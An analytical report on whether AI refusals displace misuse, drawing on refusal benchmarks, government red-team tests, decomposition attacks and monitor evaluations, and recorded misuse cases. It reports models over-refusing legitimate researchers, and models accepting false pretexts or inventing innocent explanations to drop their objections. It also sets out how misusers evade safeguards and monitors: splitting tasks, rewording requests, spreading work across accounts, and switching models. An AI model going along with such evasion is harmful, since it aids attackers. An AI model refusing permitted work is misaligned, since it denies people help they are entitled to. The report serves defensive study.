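The redistribution claim's second premise is that a refused misuser can get comparable help by another route. Whether that is true depends on more than how often models refuse. People judge refusals by three figures, which they often confuse. The refusal rate is the share of openly harmful requests that a model turns down. The success rate under determined effort is how often someone who keeps trying gets help that is useful for causing harm. Uplift is how much more a misuser achieves with a given AI system than with the best unguarded alternative, such as an open-weight model or a search engine.

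Suppose a hosted model refuses 99% of openly harmful requests. The percentages in this table are invented, and each is a misuser's chance of completing a task by one route.

| Task | Hosted model without refusals | Hosted model with refusals, after determined effort | Open-weight model | Loss due to refusals | Uplift that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a published fact | 95% | 30% | 93% | 2 points | 0 |
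| Long project, refusals hold | 60% | 15% | 20% | 40 points | 0 |
| Long project, refusals often fail | 60% | 50% | 20% | 10 points | 30 points |

A misuser takes whichever route works best, so the loss varies even though the refusal rate is 99% in every row. Someone looking for a published fact can switch to the open-weight model and lose almost nothing. On the long project, a misuser who switches because the refusals hold loses 40 points. If the refusals often fail, the misuser stays with the hosted model, loses 10 points and keeps an uplift of 30.

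More generally, let h be the chance of success with the hosted model when it refuses nothing, g the chance when it does refuse, and a the chance with the best alternative. Refusals then reduce the misuser's chance of success by

h − max(g, a).

Refusals can't reduce a user's access to capability by more than h − a, the hosted model's lead over the alternative. Better refusals bring the loss closer to that limit but can't raise the limit.

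### What models refuse

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 542 biology questions to 52 models, ten times each. Fifteen specialists wrote the questions, of which 398 were requests for hazardous information and 144 were harmless, though many of the harmless ones came close to dangerous subjects. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, refused 5.6% of the hazardous questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. The highest refusal rate among open-weight models was 47.1%, for OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B.

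The models that refused hazardous questions most often also refused harmless ones most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. The harmless questions it refused were mainly near the boundary with hazardous ones, but those can matter to people doing urgent work. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

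Refusal rates can also change within weeks of a model's release. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on the hazardous questions rose from about 46% to 74%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67% to 52%. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that built the benchmark, now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of hazardous questions throughout the autumn, while the share of harmless questions it answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% in a single week. Anthropic evidently reduced false refusals without causing the model to answer more hazardous questions, though it still refused more than 40% of harmless ones.

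That improvement came from changes to the classifiers around the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much refusals can depend on such classifiers. SecureBio asked several versions of OpenAI's model for help evading the checks that suppliers of made-to-order DNA run on customers' orders. Versions with full safeguards refused every request, but an early version with its biology classifiers switched off refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers. SecureBio considers the model's own refusals an important second layer because someone seeking to misuse the model might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI might switch them off for customers with trusted access.

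The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, covers several kinds of harm. It combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold against common attempts to bypass them. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score if the index tested only harmful requests, so it also measures how often a model answers harmless requests on the same subjects. Refusing harmful requests counts for more in the final score than answering harmless ones.

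The firm chose harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This avoids arguments about what a model should refuse, but it leaves out the dual-use questions that the redistribution claim mostly depends on. A model could score well and still answer the saboteur's question about the sprinkler system, as it probably should. Wording also matters. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that widely used safety datasets rely on overtly alarming language that real misusers would probably avoid.

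### What determined users obtain

In spring 2026, undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to get help with attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two about a bombing and the other two about attacking the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that the requests set off safeguards on all four, including refusals and account suspensions. All four still produced information that GAO judged usable for an attack, each in less than 12 hours.

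*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the design in more detail. GAO assigned the services to the two scenarios at random. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI, and planned to stop after 24 working hours if a service gave them nothing usable. Their prepared opening requests failed on every service, and they succeeded only by persisting. They showed the results to a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They didn't build anything, and couldn't verify every step of the plans.

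OpenAI later reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and found that three fell short of its current policy. The other 99% were acceptable when judged individually, but the conversation as a whole still gave GAO what it was looking for.

Clymer and colleagues judge safeguards by the delay they cause, and by that standard the ones GAO tested did poorly. GAO says the information wasn't new, but that the services assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. If so, the refusals cancelled out only a small part of the time AI saved. But GAO tested only the four hosted services. It didn't measure how long the same investigators would have needed with an open-weight model or with no AI, so its tests provide much better evidence about determined effort than about uplift. They were also single tests, and the companies say they have since changed the products.

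Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, estimates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* the chance that a single attempt to get prohibited help succeeds. For biological weapons, the estimate is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, it is 1.4% and 5.7%, respectively. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, someone who made 24 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

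Whether an attempt to get past refusals succeeds depends heavily on who makes it. In one of Gray Swan's public contests, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. The 1,179 participants who succeeded at least once averaged 133 successes each. Nearly three-quarters of participants never succeeded, although some of them may have stopped after a few tries. The participants were volunteers competing for prizes and had no crime to carry out. Still, the results suggest that refusals stop most people and only slow a skilled minority, which is roughly what the redistribution claim predicts.

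Repeating a request unchanged gets past refusals less often than the compliance rates below suggest. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one to 15 open-weight models five times. The models were acting as agents, so they could use software tools as well as write answers. They complied in about 15% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. They complied more often with requests for help with fraud (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%).

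The most permissive model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. If every run had the same independent chance of compliance, the model would have complied at least once in five runs with about 95% of the requests (1 − 0.558⁵), but it did so with only 68.3%. It must have refused some requests consistently and accepted others almost every time, so someone trying to misuse it would gain more from changing the question or the model than from asking again.

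A user who is refused by one model can often easily switch to another. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which eight of ten leading chatbots helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. Claude and Snapchat's My AI were the exceptions. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of defeating safeguards varies widely, even among the strongest hosted models.

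In biology, a misuser whose question is refused may need only one other model to get an answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions in the BioTIER test, and consulting five more models raised the total only to 388. But Marshall and colleagues recorded only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or useful, so these counts don't show whether a permissive model is capable enough to be a good substitute.

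### How far open-weight models trail

In general ability, the best open-weight models are now about three or four months behind the best proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. *The state of open source AI* (Mozilla, September 2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months.

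The lag is longer in cybersecurity. On an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores about where the leading closed models stood six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI published this result in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The three estimates use different tests and dates, so it is uncertain how much longer the cyber lag is than the general one.

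What does a lag in months mean for someone with a task to finish? Mozilla measures models by the length of task they complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore gives them an advantage of

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74.

When the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight one can manage tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours. A misuser who switched to an open-weight model would lose little on a two-hour task but much more on a 12-hour one. If the length of cyber tasks that models can manage doubled at the same rate, a lag of six and a half months would mean that the best closed model could manage cyber tasks about 2.3 times as long as the best open-weight one could. In both cases, the ratio between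 the task lengths would grow if progress sped up, even if the lag in months stayed the same.

Kimi K3's partial progress through the 32-step cyberattack fits this pattern. Refusing to carry out such an attack withholds help that the misuser can't easily get elsewhere, while refusing to explain one of its early steps may withhold almost nothing.

Evidence on the gap in biology is older and covers models that are now far out of date. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described giving its open-weight model gpt-oss extra training to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The model still performed worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

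Current hosted models are much stronger. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of requests for help with difficult laboratory problems, while human experts scored 21.6%. The model's score excludes questions it refused, so it reflects knowledge that safeguards may keep from ordinary users. An open-weight model that scored 30 points lower would still outperform the experts.

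Whether open-weight models are already dangerous may matter more. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8, which was available by May 2026, could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. If open-weight models lag hosted ones by about as long in biology as in cybersecurity, the best of them are reaching that level now. Refusals by hosted models could then withhold only the capability that the leading developers have added since the spring. This estimate is extrapolated from cybersecurity, and open-weight models may be further behind in biology, especially if their developers removed dangerous material from the training data.

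Because open-weight models keep improving, refusals mostly delay access to any particular capability. The value of the delay depends on what defenders can do with it. A software company with six months' warning can find and fix many of the flaws that a new model would reveal. Public health agencies can do less in six months, since new vaccines and better surveillance usually take longer.

### Time, skill and mistakes

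All of these comparisons rely on tests of models, but a misuser still has to turn the answers into results. A randomised trial that Marshall and colleagues summarise tested whether help from mid-2025 models made novices better at laboratory procedures relevant to virology. It found no statistically significant improvement overall, although the results suggested some benefit on individual steps.

If AI adds nothing to a novice's chance of success, refusing to help can't reduce it. But so few participants in either group completed the work that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If 5% of people finish without AI and 10% finish with it, a trial with 100 people in each group would miss this doubling about three times in four. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025.

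The trial and the GAO tests may give such different impressions because they involved different work. GAO's investigators had to find and organise information, which AI does quickly, while the novices had to handle materials and notice when something had gone wrong. Refusals may have little effect on either kind of work. An open-weight model can probably organise public information nearly as well as a hosted one, and no model in the trial clearly overcame the novices' lack of practical skill. Refusals should matter most for tasks between these two, where success depends on expert advice that only the best models give reliably.

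Reliability matters more as a project gets longer. Suppose a project has 30 steps and any uncorrected mistake makes it fail. A hosted model gives correct advice on 95% of the steps, and an open-weight model on 90%. The difference hardly matters for a single question, but over the whole project a novice who can't recognise bad advice would succeed 21% of the time with the hosted model (0.95³⁰) and 4% with the open-weight one (0.90³⁰). Being forced to switch to the open-weight model would therefore cut the novice's chances by about four-fifths.

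If an expert who catches four out of five mistakes takes on the same project, uncorrected errors fall to 1% of steps with the hosted model and 2% with the open-weight model. The expert then succeeds 74% of the time with the hosted model and 55% with the open-weight one, so switching lowers the chance of success by only about a quarter. The numbers are invented, and real mistakes are rarely all fatal, but the comparison suggests that the second premise is most nearly true for the skilled misusers who are also hardest to deter.

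Switching models is also harder for novices in other ways. A person who has never run a large model must find the hardware or pay a company that hosts one, and work out which model is good enough. A well-funded group can hire someone to do this once and then use the model for as long as it likes.

When a filter blocks legitimate researchers, they sometimes settle for a weaker Claude model. But a skilled misuser who can divide a project into harmless-looking technical questions may still get the strongest hosted model to answer many of them.

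## Harmful projects split into harmless-looking questions

Spreading a harmful project over requests that each look harmless is called task splitting, or decomposition in the research literature. It is the main reason to think that misuse displaced by refusals is harder to audit even when the misuser stays on the hosted service. The provider may keep every request, but a reviewer who reads any one of them on its own may correctly find nothing wrong with it.

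### Harm in the combination

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the innocent example of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. These questions aren't rewordings of one another, and a person who saw only the one about batteries wouldn't know it was related to a robot. The connection appears only when someone puts the answers together, and the same can be true of a weapons project.

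A model may therefore help with a harmful project without ever breaking its own rules. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) paired a capable model that had good safeguards with a weaker one that had few in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. On tasks such as writing hacking scripts and manipulative posts, the pair succeeded much more often than either model alone, sometimes ten times as often, even though the capable model produced nothing malicious.

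Glukhov and colleagues point out that data privacy has a similar problem. Organisations used to protect people in published datasets by deleting their names. This often failed, because someone could match the remaining details, such as a date of birth and a postcode, against another list. Neither detail identified anybody by itself. Privacy researchers responded by limiting how much all the published answers together could reveal about one person. Glukhov and colleagues propose a similar limit for AI models.

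### Impermissible information leakage

Safety tests usually check whether an answer is itself forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how much closer a set of answers brings someone to a forbidden conclusion, which they call impermissible information leakage. Let p be a misuser's confidence in the right answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and p′ the confidence afterwards. Then

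leakage = p′ × log(p′ / p)

Suppose the misuser starts by giving the right answer a 25% chance, the same as guessing among four options. After asking several harmless-looking questions, the misuser gives it an 80% chance. The leakage is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.25), or about 0.93. If the misuser's confidence hadn't changed, the leakage would be zero, even if the answers sounded alarming.

Multiplying by p′ gives little weight to increases that leave confidence low. Confidence grows ninefold when it rises from 10% to 90% and also when it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, but a misuser at 0.9% still doesn't know the answer. The leakage is about 1.98 for the rise to 90% and 0.02 for the rise to 0.9%.

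Glukhov and colleagues tested this on 744 questions that standard filters classed as dangerous. The questions came from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. Small models playing the misuser got more information from a larger, filtered model by splitting the questions than by using a common jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's refusals). Splitting also set off the filters less often.

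A developer could in principle cap the leakage from each answer, but leakage accumulates across answers. If the answers are independent, a cap of 0.01 on each one guarantees only that 100 answers leak no more than 1 in total, which is slightly more than the misuser in the example gained. A cap strict enough to limit the total over hundreds of questions would make many answers vague, and equally vague for a biology student who wanted the same information. Ordinary users would lose little only when what they want to know has little bearing on anything forbidden.

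### What a better filter can and can't do

A filter may miss a harmful purpose that an expert would see in the wording, and a better filter would make fewer of these mistakes. But when two people send the same words, like the saboteur and the engineer asking about the sprinkler system, any filter has to answer both or refuse both.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates what would be lost if models refused both the pieces of harmful projects and harmless requests for the same code. The researchers assembled 91 harmful programming tasks that commercial models refuse. Together the tasks need 365 separate functions, and they collected 11,393 harmless requests for those functions, about 31 for each.

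Withholding one necessary function is enough to stop a task, so a provider could choose the one that honest users request least. Even so, stopping all 91 tasks would mean refusing about 17.5% of harmless requests, and stopping a quarter of the tasks would mean refusing about 2.2%. These best-case figures assume that the filter always recognises which function a request is for, and that a misuser tries only once to get each function.

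The effect on honest users depends on how often their requests concern such functions. If one request in 100 on a general service does, refusing 17.5% of those affects fewer than one request in 500. At a security company where almost all requests do, the same refusal rate could affect more than one in six.

Refusing some of the questions can still help prevent misuse. Liao and colleagues turned 600 harmful goals into 3,000 harmless-looking questions and put them to eight models. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% outright, but withheld part of the answer to another 19.2%. DeepSeek's model refused 11.1% outright. When a separate model combined the answers, DeepSeek's tended to be less useful for the harmful goal, perhaps because an outright refusal leaves nothing to combine.

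Within the two model families that Liao and colleagues compared, larger models generally gave answers that were more useful once combined. AI judges made all these comparisons based on how useful the answers looked, so the results don't show whether anyone could have carried out the plans.

### Fifty biology questions

Brown and colleagues built a benchmark to measure both how much misusers gain by splitting and how easily a detector notices. They wanted questions that a weak model can't answer and a well-guarded one won't. They began by having GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, and then filtered the results:

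| Requirement | Questions left |
|---|---|
| None | 4,800 |
| Three capable models, all willing to answer, agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refuses to answer | 1,227 |
| Weak models are wrong in at least four runs out of five | 50 |

According to an appendix to the study, there were 7,500 candidates over three rounds, so between 0.7% and 1% survived. The "correct" answer to each question is the one the three capable models agreed on, and it could be wrong.

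The last step removed 96% of the questions that Claude had refused. If the weak models had only been guessing among the four options, each question would have had about a 63% chance of getting at least four wrong answers out of five, and more than 750 questions should have survived. These models, which date from 2024, must have been able to answer many of the questions that Claude refused, or to work out the answers from the options. Refusing those questions probably kept little from anyone. The 50 that remained are unusual because a guarded model can withhold a lot by refusing them.

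In the main comparison, a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, took the role of the misuser and could call each of seven hosted models up to 12 times per question. The table compares how often it got the correct answer with the best of four jailbreak methods for each hosted model and with the researchers' improved version of splitting.

| Hosted model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split questions |
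|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting helped most on the models that refused most. It added between 43 and 51 points for GPT-5 and the two Claude models, but only 3.5 for o3-mini, which usually answered anyway. This gap is partly unavoidable, since o3-mini already gave the right answer 78% of the time and had little room to improve. Splitting clearly beat the best jailbreak only on GPT-5 and o3. The two methods did about equally well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though it refused nearly as much as GPT-5.

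Refusals still limited the help the misuser got. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the split questions and gave fewer correct answers than the older, less capable GPT-4o did.

The benchmark counts a refusal as wrong, but someone whom GPT-5 refused could still guess among the four options and be right 25% of the time. The 1.3% score on direct questions is therefore the wrong baseline for judging what splitting added, and a jailbreak that scored 18.7% did worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 28–33% when it worked through the questions without a stronger model. Compared with that, GPT-5's help added about 17 to 23 points, less than half the 49-point difference between direct and split questions.

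Someone who knew the answers to 34% of the questions and guessed the rest would also score about 50.6%. There are only 50 questions, so if they are treated as a sample from a larger set of similar questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction.

Misusers with better open-weight models needed GPT-5 less. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 68% alone to 78% with GPT-5's help, and Qwen3-235B scored 73% either way. That 73% may be too high, because a Qwen3 model helped decide which answers counted as correct. Llama 3.1 405B gained much more, from 34% to 71%, but its score without help was low partly because it refused some questions.

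On these questions, Qwen3-235B alone did better than the small model did with GPT-5's help. A misuser who ran Qwen3-235B privately would have sent no questions to a hosted service. Splitting the project would have given that person worse results and left more evidence.

Brown and colleagues also made 15 cybersecurity questions. Splitting these questions helped less, partly because the hosted models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

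GPT-4.1 was willing to answer ordinary WMDP questions, and splitting them produced fewer correct answers than asking directly. This gives some support to the premise that refusals cause misusers to hide. A person who can get a direct answer loses accuracy by splitting the question, so a refusal creates a reason to split. But someone worried about the provider's logs might still split questions, accepting worse answers in exchange for a less revealing record, even if the model never refused.

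The experiment can't show how often people would respond in either way, because the researchers instructed a program to split the questions and no real misusers took part. Providers have, however, found similar behaviour in logs of criminals' use. The hosted models are also out of date, but *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting can still extract useful help from newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The gain depends heavily on how capable the misuser's own model is.

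### How well detectors recognise split questions

Brown and colleagues then tested whether Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, could recognise the misuser's questions. They counted prompts based on the refused questions as harmful and prompts based on ordinary WMDP questions, which leading models almost always answer, as harmless.

They measured the detector's performance by its AUC, the area under a curve that shows how many harmful prompts the detector catches at each level of false alarms. AUC equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for one that always scores the harmful prompt higher.

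| Detector | Split questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama Guard | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After training on examples of the same kind | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Even after training, the detector ranked the pair wrongly 24% of the time for split questions, compared with 11% for jailbreaks.

As a rough illustration, suppose that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, and that a provider accepts false alarms on 10% of harmless prompts. The trained detector would then catch about 39% of split questions and 67% of jailbreaks. If one prompt in 1,000 were a harmful split question, reviewers would see more than 250 false alarms for each split question the detector caught.

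These results support the premise that the displaced misuse is harder to audit, at least when reviewers see one request at a time. However, they may understate how well the detector classifies individual prompts. A split question counted as harmful because it came from a harmful project, even if its own text was innocuous, so some of the detector's apparent mistakes may have been on prompts that contained nothing harmful.

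Giving a model each user's most suspicious prompts together improved detection. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard.

The difference was greatest when harmful prompts were rare. Brown and colleagues set the detectors to catch 90% of harmful cases and calculated what share of their flags were correct:

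| Harmful prompts | Correct flags, single prompts | Correct flags, users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

When one prompt in 100 was harmful, a flagged prompt was hardly more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. Flagging users instead of single prompts worked much better, but more than four flags in five were still wrong. Flagging users also requires the provider to link requests from the same person, which it often can't do if that person has several accounts.

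Splitting may be easier to recognise when the hosted model does the whole project itself. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on simulated conversations in which users gave an AI agent harmful projects in harmless-looking steps. A monitor given only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90, and the best monitor given the whole conversation so far reached 0.96. To finish such a project, the agent has to do something harmful, such as sending stolen data, and this is visible to the monitor. In Brown and colleagues' test, the misuser combined the answers elsewhere, so the result never reached the hosted service.

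The monitors' timing was less impressive. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the project. Monitors that judged the agent's actions met this standard in only 33–50% of harmful conversations, mainly because they often raised the alarm too soon. An early alarm could still help an investigator. But the monitors could flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which would be far too many for a large service to review by hand. In addition, a single AI model wrote all the agents' messages, and nobody was trying to evade the monitors.

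### The Las Vegas explosion

Brown and colleagues introduce their study with a real attack. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Police found that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025) reports that he looked for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues treat these questions as an example of splitting because he didn't ask outright how to build a bomb.

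Scripps News' *Investigators* describes police slides showing that Livelsberger also asked directly about explosives and about buying a gun without giving personal details. A filter or reviewer could have flagged some of those questions as suspicious without seeing the rest.

None of the press accounts mentions a refusal. In CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, an OpenAI spokesperson says that ChatGPT gave information already available on the internet and warned against harmful or illegal activities. The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025) found that ChatGPT still answered the same questions afterwards, and that most search methods would have found the same information.

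There is no sign that Livelsberger asked innocuous questions because ChatGPT had refused more open ones. He needed some ordinary facts, such as what he could legally buy, and asked for them. Someone using a search engine to plan an attack might have looked up much the same things. A provider that finds harmless-looking questions in the history of someone who misused its model can't assume that a refusal caused them, and researchers who assumed this would overestimate displacement.

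Police found Livelsberger's questions only after the attack, when they recovered his chat history from one of his phones. The history helped them confirm that he had acted alone, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents. When reporters asked whether an agency could have flagged his questions beforehand, Sheriff Kevin McMahill said he didn't believe that capability existed. Livelsberger had no criminal record, and neither the FBI nor the local police had been watching him.

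## What refused users did in recorded misuse cases

Unlike Livelsberger's case, a few of the misuse cases that AI companies publish can show how people respond to refusals, because they record both what a model refused and what the user did next. They provide direct evidence about two premises of the redistribution claim: that refused misusers try another route instead of stopping, and that the refusal caused the move.

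The largest collection of recorded misuse cases is Anthropic's September 2026 report. It describes about 40 operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to fake dating apps. It mentions a refusal or a block in only about ten of them. Most of the cases therefore provide no evidence of how refusals affect users.

### Giving up part of a project

No refusal ended an entire project in any of the 40 or so operations, but some refusals stopped part of one. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a radio station. Claude refused to name real people as militants, and the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. Naming those people could have led security forces to act against them. The propaganda continued, but if the names stayed out of it, the refusal prevented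 the most dangerous part.

Another operation tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed groups in Syria. Claude declined several requests for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale, but it drafted and translated messages to the people the operator wanted to recruit. Claude also refused to profile people or write propaganda when two Iranian surveillance units asked openly, but it often agreed to build the software they used for surveillance.

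These operators stopped in some respects and carried on in others, so they don't fit the first premise, that a misuser does one or the other. Counting them only as people who persisted would miss whatever the refusals prevented.

### Asking again with a different description

Refused users most often stayed with the same model and described the request differently. In China, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a programme that suppresses dissent, but when the user asked again, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. A company selling election manipulation in Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording. After Claude recognised one of the company's documents as political defamation, the company kept building the same capability in more neutral language.

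Google describes a case in which a person asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system that had already been broken into, and Gemini declined. The person then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and got useful help. The person seems to have learned from the refusal, and used the same pretext over several weeks, including in work on phishing. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that other attackers posed as students or security researchers to get answers that Gemini would otherwise have blocked.

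The person asked openly before the refusal and used a false story afterwards, which supports the premise that refusals cause people to hide their purpose. But someone reading the whole history could still recognize the misuse, because it included the original request.

Other operators split up their work after having requests refused or blocked. An Iranian developer of surveillance tools used free accounts across 16 organisations, each with a single user. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the work into smaller tasks over later sessions. In northern Yemen, a group writing guidance software for rockets and missiles had many requests blocked. The group concealed what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its full purpose.

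Anthropic found both groups anyway. It may have found the group in Yemen too late, because by then the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that works without Claude.

### What the recovered prompt logs show

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex log the user's prompts on the machine where they run, so misusers' own computers sometimes hold a record of these exchanges. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of logs it had collected from criminals, security testers and people who may have been either. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the owners had exposed these logs online by mistake, and most had used closed models.

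The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks for getting past refusals. Users often claimed to own the target or to have permission to test it, and the model accepted this without checking. When one user planned to email tens of millions of addresses, the model first warned that the messages resembled phishing. The user then claimed that the recipients were former members of the user's own website. The names of the mailing lists suggested otherwise, but the model invented an innocent explanation for them and withdrew its objection.

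Some refusals held. A model declined to attack a live website for a Brazilian operator and asked for written authorisation, although in other sessions a brief claim to own the site was enough. In another case, a model firmly resisted helping someone build a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had supplied the basic version. That person appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic.

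These findings count against the idea that refusals force misusers to become sophisticated. If an unverified claim is enough to get past a refusal, users don't need to learn to split tasks or disguise a project as ordinary engineering. The refusals in these cases didn't stop the misuse, but they did little to hide it. The record still shows the target, the attack and the excuse, and an investigator can often check whether the user really owns the target.

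The refusals were weak, though, and a stronger filter might make a false claim useless and leave only harder methods. Talos also studied people careless enough to expose their logs, so the study can't show how often careful misusers disguise their work.

One system in the study looks closer to what the redistribution claim predicts. Hephaestus, a set of AI agents that could carry out a break-in without human help, split each attack among more than a dozen specialised agents and described their tasks in neutral language. Talos found successful attacks, mainly in Southeast Asia, and almost no sign that a model had refused. The neutral language suggests that the builders were trying to avoid refusals. Splitting the work among agents is weaker evidence of this, since developers of harmless systems do it too.

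### Moving to another model

Someone who can't persuade one model to help with misuse can try another. A Spanish-speaking operator in the Talos study spent a long time trying to get a model to look for weaknesses in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The model kept refusing, so the operator switched to an uncensored model, one without the usual refusals, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the operator's agent copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users. The refusals delayed the operator but don't seem to have kept them from getting anything the project needed.

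The best-known case of this kind comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, according to OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*. ChatGPT refused. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) says the user returned a few weeks later to update a report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with locally hosted Chinese models. OpenAI's researchers traced hashtags from the report to posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists.

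The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but it is much less clear that it caused anyone to change models. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts, and it used locally run models, especially Chinese ones. The campaign might have used those models even if ChatGPT had produced the plan.

The misuse in this case also stayed partly visible. OpenAI couldn't see the work done on other models, but it learned about the campaign because the user brought the paperwork back to ChatGPT. Someone who moves only the refused part of a project may leave enough evidence with the first provider to reveal the part they moved.

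The reason for switching models is clearer in the case of Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, known abroad as Z.ai. According to Anthropic, Zhipu was secretly using other companies' models to help train its own, a practice known as illicit distillation. It tried to distill Claude Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up after Fable's safeguards interfered. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Zhipu mainly wanted the other company's model for solving problems and used Opus 4.6 to grade the answers.

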